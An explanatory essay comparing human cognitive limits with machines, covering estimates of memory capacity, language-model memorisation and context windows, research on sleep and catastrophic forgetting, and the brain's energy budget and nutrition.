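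Ericsson and Charness (1994) claim in *Expert Performance* that experts can acquire skills that circumvent the basic limits of working memory. That is fair within one field, but the skill takes a long time to learn and, as Faloon's performance with letters shows, doesn't transfer. Working memory therefore holds people back most when the material is new to them. A mind that could hold forty unrelated items would have little advantage over a grandmaster at remembering chess positions, but a much larger one in its first week of studying an unfamiliar science.

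### Three estimates of long-term memory

Estimates of how much people can remember over a lifetime range from about a hundred megabytes to tens of terabytes. Landauer (1986) based the lowest estimate, in *How Much Do People Remember?*, on behaviour. Merkle (1988) explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. To allow for lucky guesses, he often compared people who had studied the material with people who had not. He then divided the amount of information retained by the time spent studying.

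Landauer found that people remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day for 70 years, or about 1.5 billion seconds, would store about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer's own estimates, some of which allow for forgetting, were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle warns that the figure is probably right only to within a factor of ten and that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

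Zheng and Meister calculated an upper limit on how much a person could remember. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years and forgot nothing would store about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe 10 bits per second as the pace of a champion at memorising cards, but the champion's measured rate was about 18 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if every letter controlled a different feature of the brain's wiring.

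The highest estimate of memory capacity comes from counting synapses. The brain has about 100 trillion of them, and each can store about 5 bits by varying in strength. That gives 500 trillion bits, which Zheng and Meister put at about 50 terabytes. Other counts of synapses range from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so uncertainty about the count alone could make this estimate ten times too high or too low.

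These figures differ because Landauer measured how much people could show they had remembered, while Zheng and Meister calculated how much information people could have taken in. The second figure is about 30 times the first. Zheng and Meister assumed five times the rate, one and a half times the waking hours and nearly one and a half times the lifespan, which together account for a factor of about 11. The remaining factor of 3 comes from using Landauer's rounder figure of 1 billion bits instead of 3 billion.

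The synapse count exceeds the ceiling by a factor of more than 10,000, and no adjustment to rates or lifespans will close that gap. The count includes every combination of synaptic strengths, even the enormous number that would leave a person unable to see or breathe. It also assumes that synapses store lasting memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, reviews reasons to doubt this. In the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories, most of the tiny spines that carry synapses last only about two weeks. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that neurons store memories through the activity of their genes, but he presents part of this as speculation. If he is right, we can learn little about how much people can remember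 by counting synapses.

The ceiling would be too low if people learn a great deal unconsciously, in particular about controlling their bodies. It also counts only information from outside, not the space that memories take up. A child who understands addition could work out the multiplication table, so in principle the table contains no new information. Children memorise it anyway, because recalling 7 × 8 is faster than adding seven eights. A brain may use a lot of its capacity to store such ready-made answers.

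### Whether storage or retrieval is the binding limit

Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) tested how much detail people remember from a brief look by showing them 2,500 pictures of objects for 3 seconds each, over about five and a half hours. Participants then saw pairs of pictures and had to say which of the two they had seen before. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

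A person who guesses gets half of these questions right, so a score of 88 per cent suggests that people remembered about 76 per cent of the pictures in that condition. Yet hardly anybody could list 1,900 objects after such a session. The gap between recognition and recall is smaller for classroom learning. According to Willingham (2015), people lost about 28 per cent of what they had learned when they had to produce the answer themselves, but only an average of 16 per cent across 52 experiments when they had to recognise it.

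Recognition requires less information than recall. To choose between two pictures of a cup, it's enough to remember that the handle was on the left, whereas drawing the cup from memory requires much more detail. Some of the difference between recall and recognition must therefore come from incomplete memories, not just from failures to find what is stored.

Faloon's case is better evidence for a retrieval problem. After several months of training, he usually spent about five minutes at the end of a session recalling the digits he had heard, and he got about 80 per cent of them. Once, Chase and Ericsson asked him to keep trying. After about an hour, he had recalled all but one group of four digits, so nearly all the digits he had missed in the first five minutes were still in his memory. Untrained people remember almost nothing from such a session, probably because they never connect the digits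 to anything they already know.

Storage space therefore probably does not limit human memory. Adults show no sign of running out of room on any of the three estimates, and doubling the number of synapses someone has would probably improve their memory very little. The main limits are how slowly people take in information and how unreliably they retrieve it. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs for storage alone.

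Zheng and Meister doubt stories of photographic memory, which seem to contradict the claim that people take in information slowly. They argue that anyone who could memorise a page at a glance would dominate memory contests, and no one does. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in about 4 bits per second. The one striking scientific report, from 1970, describes a person who could apparently combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days. This would require about 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports have followed.

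### Would more memory help?

Some neuroscientists think that forgetting is useful. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, Richards and Frankland (2017) argue that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that a perfect record of the past may hinder this. On their account, forgetting weakens outdated information, so that a person whose office has moved stops walking to the old building. It also removes details that won't recur. After a bad meal, for example, it is more useful to remember that the chicken was undercooked than that the restaurant had green curtains. Statisticians face the same problem when a model fits the random variation in its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly.

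People with highly superior autobiographical memory are only weak evidence on whether greater memory capacity would help or do harm, because their advantage is evidently limited to remembering their own past. Parker, Cahill and McGaugh (2006) described the first case, a woman who could say what she had done on almost any date since her early teens. She called her memory a burden, and it hadn't made rote learning at school easy for her. LePort and colleagues (2012) later studied eleven people with the same ability and found that they were about average on most standard laboratory tests of memory. Patihis and colleagues (2013) found that people with this ability form false memories as readily as others do.

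A small working memory might also have an advantage, at least for children. Jeffrey Elman (1993) trained a simple neural network, a program made of units whose connections adjust with training, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Many of the sentences had clauses inside them, as in "the boys who chase the dog see the girl", where "see" has to agree with "boys", not "dog". The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and added complex ones later. It also succeeded when he gave it complex sentences throughout but wiped its memory every few words at first and less often later. He suggested that children learn language well partly because they can't yet hold a whole complicated sentence in mind, which forces them to learn the simple patterns first.

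Rohde and Plaut (1999) tried to reproduce Elman's result and couldn't. Their networks learned a similar language from the full range of sentences without starting small. When the sentences also followed rules of meaning, such as which animals chase which, starting small made the results worse. Rohde and Plaut suggested that Elman's network had failed on complex sentences because its initial connection strengths were too close to zero. Developers of language models often train on short passages first and longer ones later, but mainly because long passages take more computing time. As things stand, Elman's result is a poor reason to think that a small memory makes a better learner.

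Richards and Frankland's case for forgetting is stronger, but it applies best to a system in which the same memories serve as both a record and a guide to action. An engineer can separate these roles by building a machine that keeps every detail in an archive but bases its decisions on a summary. The machine could go back to the archive if the summary turned out to be wrong, but it would still have to find the right item among billions, and people already have trouble with that kind of search.

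### What language models store

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated the storage capacity of language models. A model can complete a sentence correctly either because it has memorised the sentence or because it has learned English, so they trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and increased the amount of data until the models could memorise no more. The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to bigger ones is an extrapolation.

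With that caution, it's possible to work out how large a model would have to be to match each estimate of human memory:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Bytes | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of what people retain | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes | about 280 million |
| The most a person could take in over a century | 3 × 10¹⁰ | under 4 gigabytes | 8 to 9 billion |
| Synapses times bits per synapse | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 50 terabytes | about 140 trillion |

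A model with 9 billion parameters can run on a good laptop. Machines surpassed people in storage years ago if behavioural estimates of human memory are right, but estimates based on synapse counts imply that even a model with a trillion parameters would have less than a hundredth of a brain's capacity. The behavioural estimates are more relevant to what a mind can achieve, because unused capacity doesn't help people answer questions.

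People have plenty of room in long-term memory but take in information slowly, whereas models take it in very quickly and run short of room. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens. At 4 characters per token and 1 bit per character, that is 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times as much as a person could absorb in a century. By Morris and colleagues' figure, the version with 70 billion parameters could store only about 1/240 of that, so it has to compress the text and lose most of the detail. Morris and colleagues found that when the training text outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. Richards and Frankland say forgetting does something similar for animals.

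### Context windows

The nearest thing to working memory in a language model is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. By 2025 several developers offered windows of a million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*. Comparing this with the four chunks of human working memory overstates the model's advantage, because having a text in the window is more like having a book open on the desk than holding its contents in mind. The model still has to find the relevant passages and connect them.

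A model's accuracy tends to fall as its context window fills. In 2025 Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a test in which a model must answer a question using one relevant sentence hidden in a long text. The question and the sentence share no key words. For example, the sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. All 13 models tested officially accepted at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. One likely reason is that a model gives every earlier token a share of its attention, so a longer text contains more passages that compete with the right one.

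Newer models are much better at retrieving details from long texts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on a retrieval test with eight similar items hidden in about a million tokens, against 18.5 per cent for its earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the developer's own figures. No person could do this from memory after one reading, but a person with the text and a search function might do it perfectly, though much more slowly.

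Retrieval tests also don't show whether a model can relate more things at once than a person can. A model could be superb at finding one sentence in a million tokens but mediocre at understanding an interaction among five variables.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the contents of the context window don't become part of its long-term memory. Information from one conversation is unavailable in the next unless software saves notes and puts them back in the window. Developers can train the model further on the new material, but it may then lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

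## Whether sleep is a cost that machines avoid

People learn new things every day without losing most of their old skills, and sleep may be part of the reason. It is also the longest interruption to human work. An adult who sleeps 8 hours a night is awake for 16, so removing the need for sleep would multiply waking time by 1.5.

Without sleep, someone who already works every waking hour could increase their working time by a factor of 1.5 at most. A person with an eight-hour job could double their working time by working through the eight hours they now sleep, but they already have eight free waking hours, so sleep isn't what limits how much they work. Organisations can also keep working around the clock by using shifts, as hospitals do. A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the 40-fold advantage in output that a language model had over the typist. Sleep would matter more to the argument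 if it limited how well people think as well as how long.

### What loss of sleep does

Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) tested whether people can get used to sleeping less. They randomly assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed a night for 14 nights, and kept another group awake for three nights. Those given 4 or 6 hours got steadily worse at every task over the two weeks, until some of their scores were as bad as those of people who had missed two whole nights. They were largely unaware of the decline. They felt sleepier after the first short nights, but then their sleepiness ratings rose only slightly as their performance kept falling.

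The researchers also counted lapses, which are failures to respond to a signal in time. Lapses increased almost in proportion to total time awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends 6 hours in bed is awake for at least 18, which adds up to about 30 excess hours in two weeks. Their waking day is 12.5% longer than the 16 hours left after 8 hours in bed, but few people would knowingly accept the added lapses in work that requires constant attention.

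Sleep loss harms some abilities much more than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. It expressed each effect in standard deviations, where −1 would take an average person down to about the 16th percentile of rested people.

| Ability | Measure | Effect of sleep loss |
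|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Lapses | −0.76 |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.56 |
| Complex attention | Accuracy | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory | Recall | −0.38 |
| Processing speed | Accuracy | −0.25 |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.13 |

On these figures, sleep loss would move an average person down to about the 22nd percentile for lapses but only to the 45th for reasoning. The effects on reasoning and on the accuracy of fast processing were not statistically significant, but Lim and Dinges warn that they may have had too few studies to detect them. Some reasoning studies found no effect, while a few found a drop of more than one standard deviation.

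One explanation for the pattern is that sleep loss impairs performance most on dull tasks, because people have to force themselves to concentrate on them, whereas a logic puzzle holds their attention. Another is that sleep loss mainly affects the prefrontal cortex. But reasoning also depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, so the small effect on reasoning fits the first explanation better. Even so, performance on a puzzle that takes a few minutes is a poor guide to performance on a month-long proof, where one lapse can introduce an error that ruins everything after it. A mind that never tired might therefore gain more in reliability than in cleverness.

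### What happens during sleep

Some of the best evidence on what sleep does concerns memory. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded activity in the rat hippocampus, where some cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards. The usual explanation is that the hippocampus stores events quickly and then replays them many times so that the cortex, which learns slowly, can absorb them.

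To test whether replay matters, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany it in rats resting after training. These rats learned a maze less well than rats that received the pulses at other moments. Sleep may be a good time for replay, but replay also occurs in awake rats, for instance when they pause at the end of a track.

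Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli argue that the main purpose of sleep is to weaken synapses. Learning strengthens many synapses during the day, and stronger synapses need more energy and space. If this went on indefinitely, synapses would have no room left to strengthen and learning would stop. Tononi and Cirelli propose that the sleeping brain scales most of them back while preserving the differences between them that store memories. They think this has to happen while the brain is cut off from the outside world, because otherwise it would favour whatever it was dealing with at the time.

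A 2017 study measured 6,920 synapses in the cortex of mice and found that the area of contact was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after time awake. The largest synapses hardly changed, as expected if sleep spares well-established memories. But Guang Yang and colleagues (2014) watched new synaptic spines grow in sleeping mice that had just learned to run on a rotating rod, so sleep must also build some connections.

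A third theory is that sleep clears waste from the brain. *Sleep-Dependent Clearance of Brain Metabolites via the Glymphatic System*, a review, describes the mouse experiment that made this theory popular. During sleep or anaesthesia, the space between the mice's brain cells grew by about 60 per cent, and more of the fluid that surrounds the brain flowed in. This fluid was thought to carry the waste away.

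Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, found the opposite. They injected a fluorescent dye deep into the brains of male mice and used an optical fibre to measure how much of it reached the front of the cortex. They calculated how much would arrive if the dye spread without any leaving the brain, and treated the shortfall as the amount cleared. Two to three hours after the injection, mice given salt water instead of an anaesthetic had cleared 70 to 80 per cent of the dye. Sleeping mice cleared less than waking ones, and so did mice under each of three anaesthetics. Brain slices taken after three and five hours confirmed that more dye remained in the sleeping and anaesthetised mice.

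Miao and colleagues think earlier researchers misread their own results. Those researchers put dye in the fluid around the brain and saw it travel further into the cortex during sleep. But the dye could have built up because less of it was leaving, rather than because more was entering.

Other scientists disagreed about the new experiment in comments on Alzforum, an Alzheimer's research website. Jonathan Kipnis's group objected that some injections were large enough to distort the tissue and that the researchers had excluded recordings that fitted their theoretical curves badly. Takeshi Iwatsubo pointed out that brains remove proteins in several ways that a small dye may not reveal. A group in Bern considered the method sound and said the result agreed with their earlier finding that fluid drains faster from the brains of awake mice. Franks and Wisden (2025), who worked on the experiment,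 later replied to a critique called *A curious concept of CNS clearance*.

Human evidence favours the cleaning theory more than the 2024 mouse experiment does. *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans* (Wrzesień, Pobozy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which doctors injected a tracer into patients' spinal fluid and followed it with brain scans. A night without sleep slowed the tracer's removal, and the next night's sleep didn't fully make up for this. In a separate trial with 39 people, morning blood samples contained more amyloid-beta and tau, proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease, after normal sleep than after a night awake. Sleep may have helped move these proteins out of the brain, but blood levels also depend on how much of each protein the body makes and breaks down.

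Lyckenvik, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep reduces CSF concentrations of beta-amyloid and tau*, found lower levels of beta-amyloid and tau in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord after sleep. This too could have another cause, since a small pilot study described in *Alzheimer’s disease as a multilevel pathological network* suggests that people produce more beta-amyloid when they stay awake. Jurgen Claassen said on Alzforum that his group had found no extra amyloid in Dutch harbour pilots after about 20 years of badly disrupted sleep. On balance, a night's sleep probably helps to clear some substances from the human brain, but it is much less certain that this is why people sleep.

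### Whether people could need less sleep

A few people seem to need much less sleep than others. In 2009 Ying He and colleagues described a mother and daughter with a rare variant of the gene DEC2 who slept about 6¼ hours a night, while relatives without the variant slept about 8. Mice with the same variant also slept less than ordinary mice. In 2014 another group reported a twin with a different DEC2 variant. He slept about an hour less than his brother and made fewer lapses when both stayed awake for 38 hours. In 2025 Guanghui Chen and colleagues linked short sleep to a variant of SIK3, a gene for an enzyme that helps to regulate sleep. Mice engineered to carry this variant slept about half an hour less a day.

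These findings rest on very few people. Michael Weedon and colleagues (2022) searched data on more than 190,000 people in four large studies for variants reported to cause short sleep, including some in DEC2. The carriers they found did not sleep unusually little. Researchers had discovered the variants in families chosen because some members slept so little, so other genes or habits may have contributed to their short sleep. Even taken at face value, the DEC2 family's result would lengthen the waking day by only about 11 per cent.

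People also differ in how much sleep loss impairs them. In *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) concluded that these differences behave like a stable trait, although they didn't know its biological basis. A person who copes well with a short night may still accumulate harm that a test of attention would miss.

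Other species show that eight hours of sleep is not a biological constant. Elephant seals sleep about two hours a day during their months at sea, though they sleep about ten on land. Wild African elephants, whose brains are larger than human brains, also sleep about two hours a day. But every well-studied animal sleeps, even though a sleeping animal can't watch for predators. This suggests that sleep does something important, and that biologists might be able to shorten it but would have trouble eliminating it.

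Drugs that make people sleep don't necessarily provide the benefits of sleep. *Sleep-Dependent Clearance of Brain Metabolites via the Glymphatic System* reports that in mice, the sleeping pill zolpidem suppressed the slow chemical rhythms that help drive fluid through the brain, and reduced the flow. To develop a drug that packs a night's benefits into two hours, scientists would first need to know which parts of sleep people can't do without.

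### Upkeep of living tissue or a requirement of learning

A digital mind will not need sleep if sleep only maintains living tissue, but it will need something similar if every system that keeps learning has to process its memories offline.

Some of the evidence that sleep is for upkeep comes from animals that have little to remember. *Cassiopea*, a jellyfish with nerve cells but no brain, pulses more slowly at night, responds sluggishly when disturbed and rests more after researchers keep it active. Sleep therefore probably existed before anything like a cortex did. Alexandra Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) found that fruit flies deprived of sleep died early because damaging molecules built up in their guts. Antioxidants, which neutralise these molecules, let the flies live a normal lifespan with almost no sleep. *Sleep-dependent clearance of brain lipids by peripheral blood cells* (Cho, Youngstrom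 and colleagues, 2026) reports another form of upkeep in flies, in which blood cells remove fats from the brain.

Learning also seems to create a need for sleep. In 2004 Reto Huber and colleagues had people practise moving a cursor while a computer secretly rotated its movements. That night, the slow electrical waves of deep sleep were stronger over the part of the brain that had done the learning, and people with a larger increase improved more by the next day. The result is hard to explain if the brain sleeps only to repair general wear, although a region that has worked hard might also need more repair.

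Sleep probably helps both to repair cells and to sort memories. Early animals may have needed rest for their cells, and later animals with larger brains could have used the same quiet period for memory. If so, people's need for sleep doesn't show that learning requires it, since evolution often puts existing arrangements to new uses. Artificial networks are a better test because they can learn but have no tissue to repair.

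### Forgetting and replay in artificial networks

Catastrophic forgetting arises because the same parameters store many skills. Training adjusts every parameter in whatever direction reduces errors on the current examples. If those examples all come from a new task, the measured error doesn't include mistakes on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this forgetting in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. After fifteen rounds of practice on the twos problems, the network got none of the ones problems right.

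A simple way to keep a neural network from forgetting old sums as it learns new ones is to mix examples of both in its training. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does much the same, with replay from the hippocampus mixing recent events with older knowledge. They argued that the cortex has to learn slowly, because a fast learner that stored everything in shared connections would keep overwriting what it already knew. This is the best argument that the need for offline processing isn't peculiar to biology.

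Timothy Tadros and colleagues (2022) tried a remedy closer to sleep. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, beginning with 0 and 1. By the end, it recognised only the last pair, so its accuracy on all ten digits was about 20 per cent. They then repeated the training with a sleep-like phase after each pair, feeding the network random signals based on the average of the images it had already seen. A connection grew stronger when activity in one unit led another to fire, and weaker when the second unit fired without the first. The sleep-like phase reactivated traces of the older digits, and final accuracy rose to nearly 50 per cent.

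The recovery is striking because the sleep-like phase uses no stored images, but a network trained on all ten digits together would get more than 95 per cent right. Retraining on some stored old examples also tends to work better than the sleep-like phase. The experiment shows that sleep-like activity can protect memories in a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine needs it.

The language models that most people use avoid the problem because their parameters stay fixed while they are in use. Developers train them beforehand, which can take months, and shuffle the material so that different subjects are mixed together. In a sense, this training takes the place of sleep.

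In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes about it and then train on the notes. Its score on questions about the passages, answered without the text, rose from about 33 to 47 per cent. But as it trained on notes for one passage after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones, which shows that catastrophic forgetting still occurs in modern models.

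*Language Models Need Sleep*, a paper submitted to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes giving language models a sleep phase. During this phase, a model moves recent material from its temporary memory into its parameters, then practises on examples it has generated itself, which the paper calls dreaming. The design borrows from theories of how sleep consolidates human memory, so its success would be some evidence that those theories describe a useful way to learn, though not that every learner must work that way.

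Some offline processing prepares a model for later questions without changing its parameters, so it has little in common with consolidation during sleep. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Kevin Lin and colleagues let a model study a text before anyone had asked about it and write down conclusions that might be useful later. On two sets of adapted mathematics problems, the model then needed about a fifth as much computation to answer a question with the same accuracy. When several questions concerned the same text, the total cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. The savings were greatest when the questions were easy to predict.

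### Why an offline phase need not interrupt work

Even if continual learning requires something like sleep, a machine doesn't have to stop working for it. An operator can keep one copy of a model working while other hardware trains a second copy on the day's material, then switch to the updated copy. The closest equivalent in animals is probably the dolphin, which sleeps with one half of its brain at a time so that it can keep swimming and come up to breathe.

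If a machine needs an offline phase, its operator can keep the service running by paying for extra hardware and electricity. Suppose the offline phase needs half as much computing as the day's work, just as 8 hours of sleep is half of 16 hours awake. The operator then needs 1.5 times as much hardware to run the service without a break, which is also the ratio of a 24-hour day to 16 waking hours. The operator can also finish the training sooner, up to a point, by spreading it over more machines, whereas a person can't add a second brain to shorten the night's sleep.

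Switching copies delays the benefit of training. Until the switch, the working copy has to keep new material in its context window or in notes. The delay hardly matters for a program that answers questions about train times, but it matters more for one that has to learn an unfamiliar job within a few hours, because notes may record what happened without giving it the skill that practice would.

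## Food and the energy cost of thinking

A human brain has to run on a nearly fixed supply of power, whereas an operator can keep a machine working through an offline phase by paying for more electricity. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's supply at about 17 watts, and other estimates range from 10 to 20. An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body consumes at rest. In early childhood, its share can reach half.

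Rees named metabolism as one limit on organic brains. Food could limit thought in several ways, because someone who has skipped lunch, a child who grows up malnourished and a well-fed adult may each lack something different, or nothing at all.

### Where the energy goes

Brain cells get nearly all their energy from glucose and oxygen, which they use to make ATP, the molecule that powers the cell's work. The brain stores very little energy, so the blood has to deliver glucose continuously. Neurons use much of their ATP to pump charged atoms across their outer membranes. This pumping maintains the resting potential, a steady voltage that keeps the cell ready to fire, and restores the balance of charged atoms after it fires.

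According to Jamadar and colleagues, signalling takes about 70 per cent of the energy in grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and synapses. Synapses account for 49 per cent and the pulses for only 9. In white matter, which consists mainly of long nerve fibres, signalling takes 18 per cent. *The restless brain* gives 60 to 80 per cent for the brain as a whole, but warns about how researchers arrived at that figure. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports instead that maintaining the voltage across membranes takes at least half of the brain's energy. Signalling is probably the largest use of energy in grey matter, but it is less clear that it dominates the brain's total energy use.

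### Why few neurons can be highly active at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how many pulses the human cortex can afford. From measurements of glucose use, he calculated that the cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Roughly half of this powers the pumps, and most of that half goes on resting potentials, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for pulses. Each pulse costs the pumps about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, largely because it acts on thousands of synapses. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the sum is:

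3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 9.3 pulses per neuron per minute

This is about 0.16 pulses a second, or one every six seconds. A neuron busy with a task fires much faster. Lennie counts ten pulses in a fifth of a second, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. At that rate, the cortex has enough energy for only about 1 neuron in 312 to be active at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

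The result depends heavily on some of the inputs. If the pumps took 40 per cent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the sustainable rate would fall from 0.16 to 0.02 pulses a second. When Lennie set several inputs to extreme values that favoured more pulses, the rate rose to 0.94, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to be active at once. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports later measurements in which pulses use much less energy than the standard budgets assume, although recycling chemical signals at synapses may use more. But even if sending pulses along nerve fibres took no energy, Lennie's rate would not double, because synapses account for more than half of the energy used per pulse.

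Quanta Magazine gives an average firing rate of 4 pulses a second, 25 times Lennie's figure. The difference may be partly because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones, a bias that Lennie suspects in recordings from the visual cortex. He calculates that neurons in the cortex firing at an average of 1.8 pulses a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

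A shortage of energy doesn't explain why people can pursue only one line of thought, though it is an obvious candidate for the scarce resource that Zheng and Meister could not find when they asked why people think so slowly. Lennie links his result to attention, since a brain that doesn't have enough energy to run everything at once has to direct it to the regions that a task needs. However, 1 neuron in 312 is still about 60 million neurons, some 300 times as many as a fruit fly has for flying, courting and fighting. Lennie says that the scarcity of pulses caps the total activity of the cortex but doesn't imply that people can do only one or a few tasks at a time.

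A limited energy supply may explain why individual neurons are so slow. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that evolution has favoured the most information per molecule of ATP rather than the most overall. A neuron would transmit information fastest at about 250 pulses a second, but it transmits the most per unit of energy at fewer than 10. Synapses also save energy by passing on a signal only about 20 per cent of the time. This evidence supports Rees's claim about metabolism better than the slowness of deliberate thought does. An engineer with cheap electricity could choose speed over energy efficiency.

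### What concentration adds

Jamadar and colleagues found that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent. They reviewed studies that used PET scans, which follow radioactively labelled glucose through the brain, and MRI scans, which detect changes in blood flow and oxygen. Five per cent of the brain's 17 watts is 0.85 watts. Eight hours of concentration would therefore use less than 7 extra watt-hours, or about 6 kilocalories, roughly the energy in a third of a teaspoon of sugar.

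The 5 per cent is only the extra energy that directed thought uses beyond undirected thought, because people in a scanner with nothing to do still daydream, remember and plan. Changes in particular regions can be larger. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 per cent when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern, while regions that are busy during rest become less active once a task begins. Making a task harder after someone has started it adds little to the energy used.

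Padamsey says that people who tire after hard thinking have not run out of calories. He suspects that mental fatigue evolved to save energy when food was scarce, since the extra 5 per cent the brain uses during hard thinking would add up to a day's supply for the brain over 20 days. He may be right, but that 5 per cent is 0.85 watts, less than 1 per cent of what the whole body uses at rest, which seems too small a saving to explain such a strong feeling.

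### Missed meals

Missing a meal has almost no effect on how well healthy adults think. *Acute effects of fasting on cognitive performance* (2025), by the psychologists Christoph Bamberg and David Moreau, combined 71 studies with 3,484 participants, whose median fast lasted 12 hours. The average difference between fasting and fed people was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.10. A difference of 0.02 would be 0.3 points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

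The body protects the brain from short gaps between meals. It stores glucose as glycogen, and when that runs low after about 12 hours, it begins to turn fat into ketones, which the brain can also use. Many of the experiments ended around when this switch begins, so they are less informative about fasting for days. Published accounts of longer fasts also conflict. The abstract of the meta-analysis reports modest declines in performance as fasts get longer, but Moreau (2025) wrote in *Does fasting dull your mental edge?* that longer fasts went with a smaller gap between fasting and fed people.

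Moreau lists some exceptions to the general result. Children and adolescents did worse when they had not eaten. Fasting people also tended to do worse late in the day and on tasks that involved food, presumably because hunger distracted them.

People can feel less sharp without performing worse. Bamberg, Reichenberger and Blechert (2025), in *Stable cognitive performance while adapting to intermittent fasting*, ran a randomised trial with 122 people in which one group skipped breakfast and fasted for 16 hours a day over ten days. The fasting group scored no lower on tests than the control group, but felt less focused before noon than after eating. By contrast, Van Dongen's short sleepers hardly noticed that their performance had become much worse.

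### Undernutrition in childhood

A poor diet in childhood can do lasting harm even when it supplies enough energy. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that guide the growth of the brain. Nico Bleichrodt and Marise Born (1994) combined studies of communities with and without enough iodine and found an average difference of 13.5 IQ points. Karim Bougma and colleagues (2013) looked only at children aged five or under and found differences of about 7 to 10 points. These differences are much larger than the effect of missing breakfast, but communities that lack iodine may also be poorer or have worse schools, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of iodine.

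Randomised trials avoid that problem. In 2006 Michael Zimmermann and colleagues gave either iodine or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient schoolchildren in Albania, aged 10 to 12. About six months later, those given iodine did better on four of seven cognitive tests. Some of the harm is therefore reversible even at that age.

A shortage of protein and energy also matters. From 1969, researchers in Guatemala provided a nutritious drink in some villages and a much less nutritious one in others. John Maluccio and colleagues (2009) tested the children decades later. Those who had access to the better drink before age three scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in reading and reasoning. The experiment covered only four villages, so other differences between the villages could account for part of the gap.

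Food limits the thinking of children like these, because supplying the missing nutrient is enough to improve it. This limit is also one of the cheapest to remove, since adding iodine to salt costs very little. But a better diet brings malnourished children closer to the abilities of well-nourished ones, and the argument from biological limits is about whether machines could surpass well-nourished people too.

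### Whether a healthy adult needs more power

Well-fed adults can't think better by eating more, because their bodies keep blood glucose within a narrow range. Jamadar and colleagues associate levels above that range with poorer memory. The brain's energy supply is part of its design, which evolved when food was scarce and a larger brain would have needed more of it.

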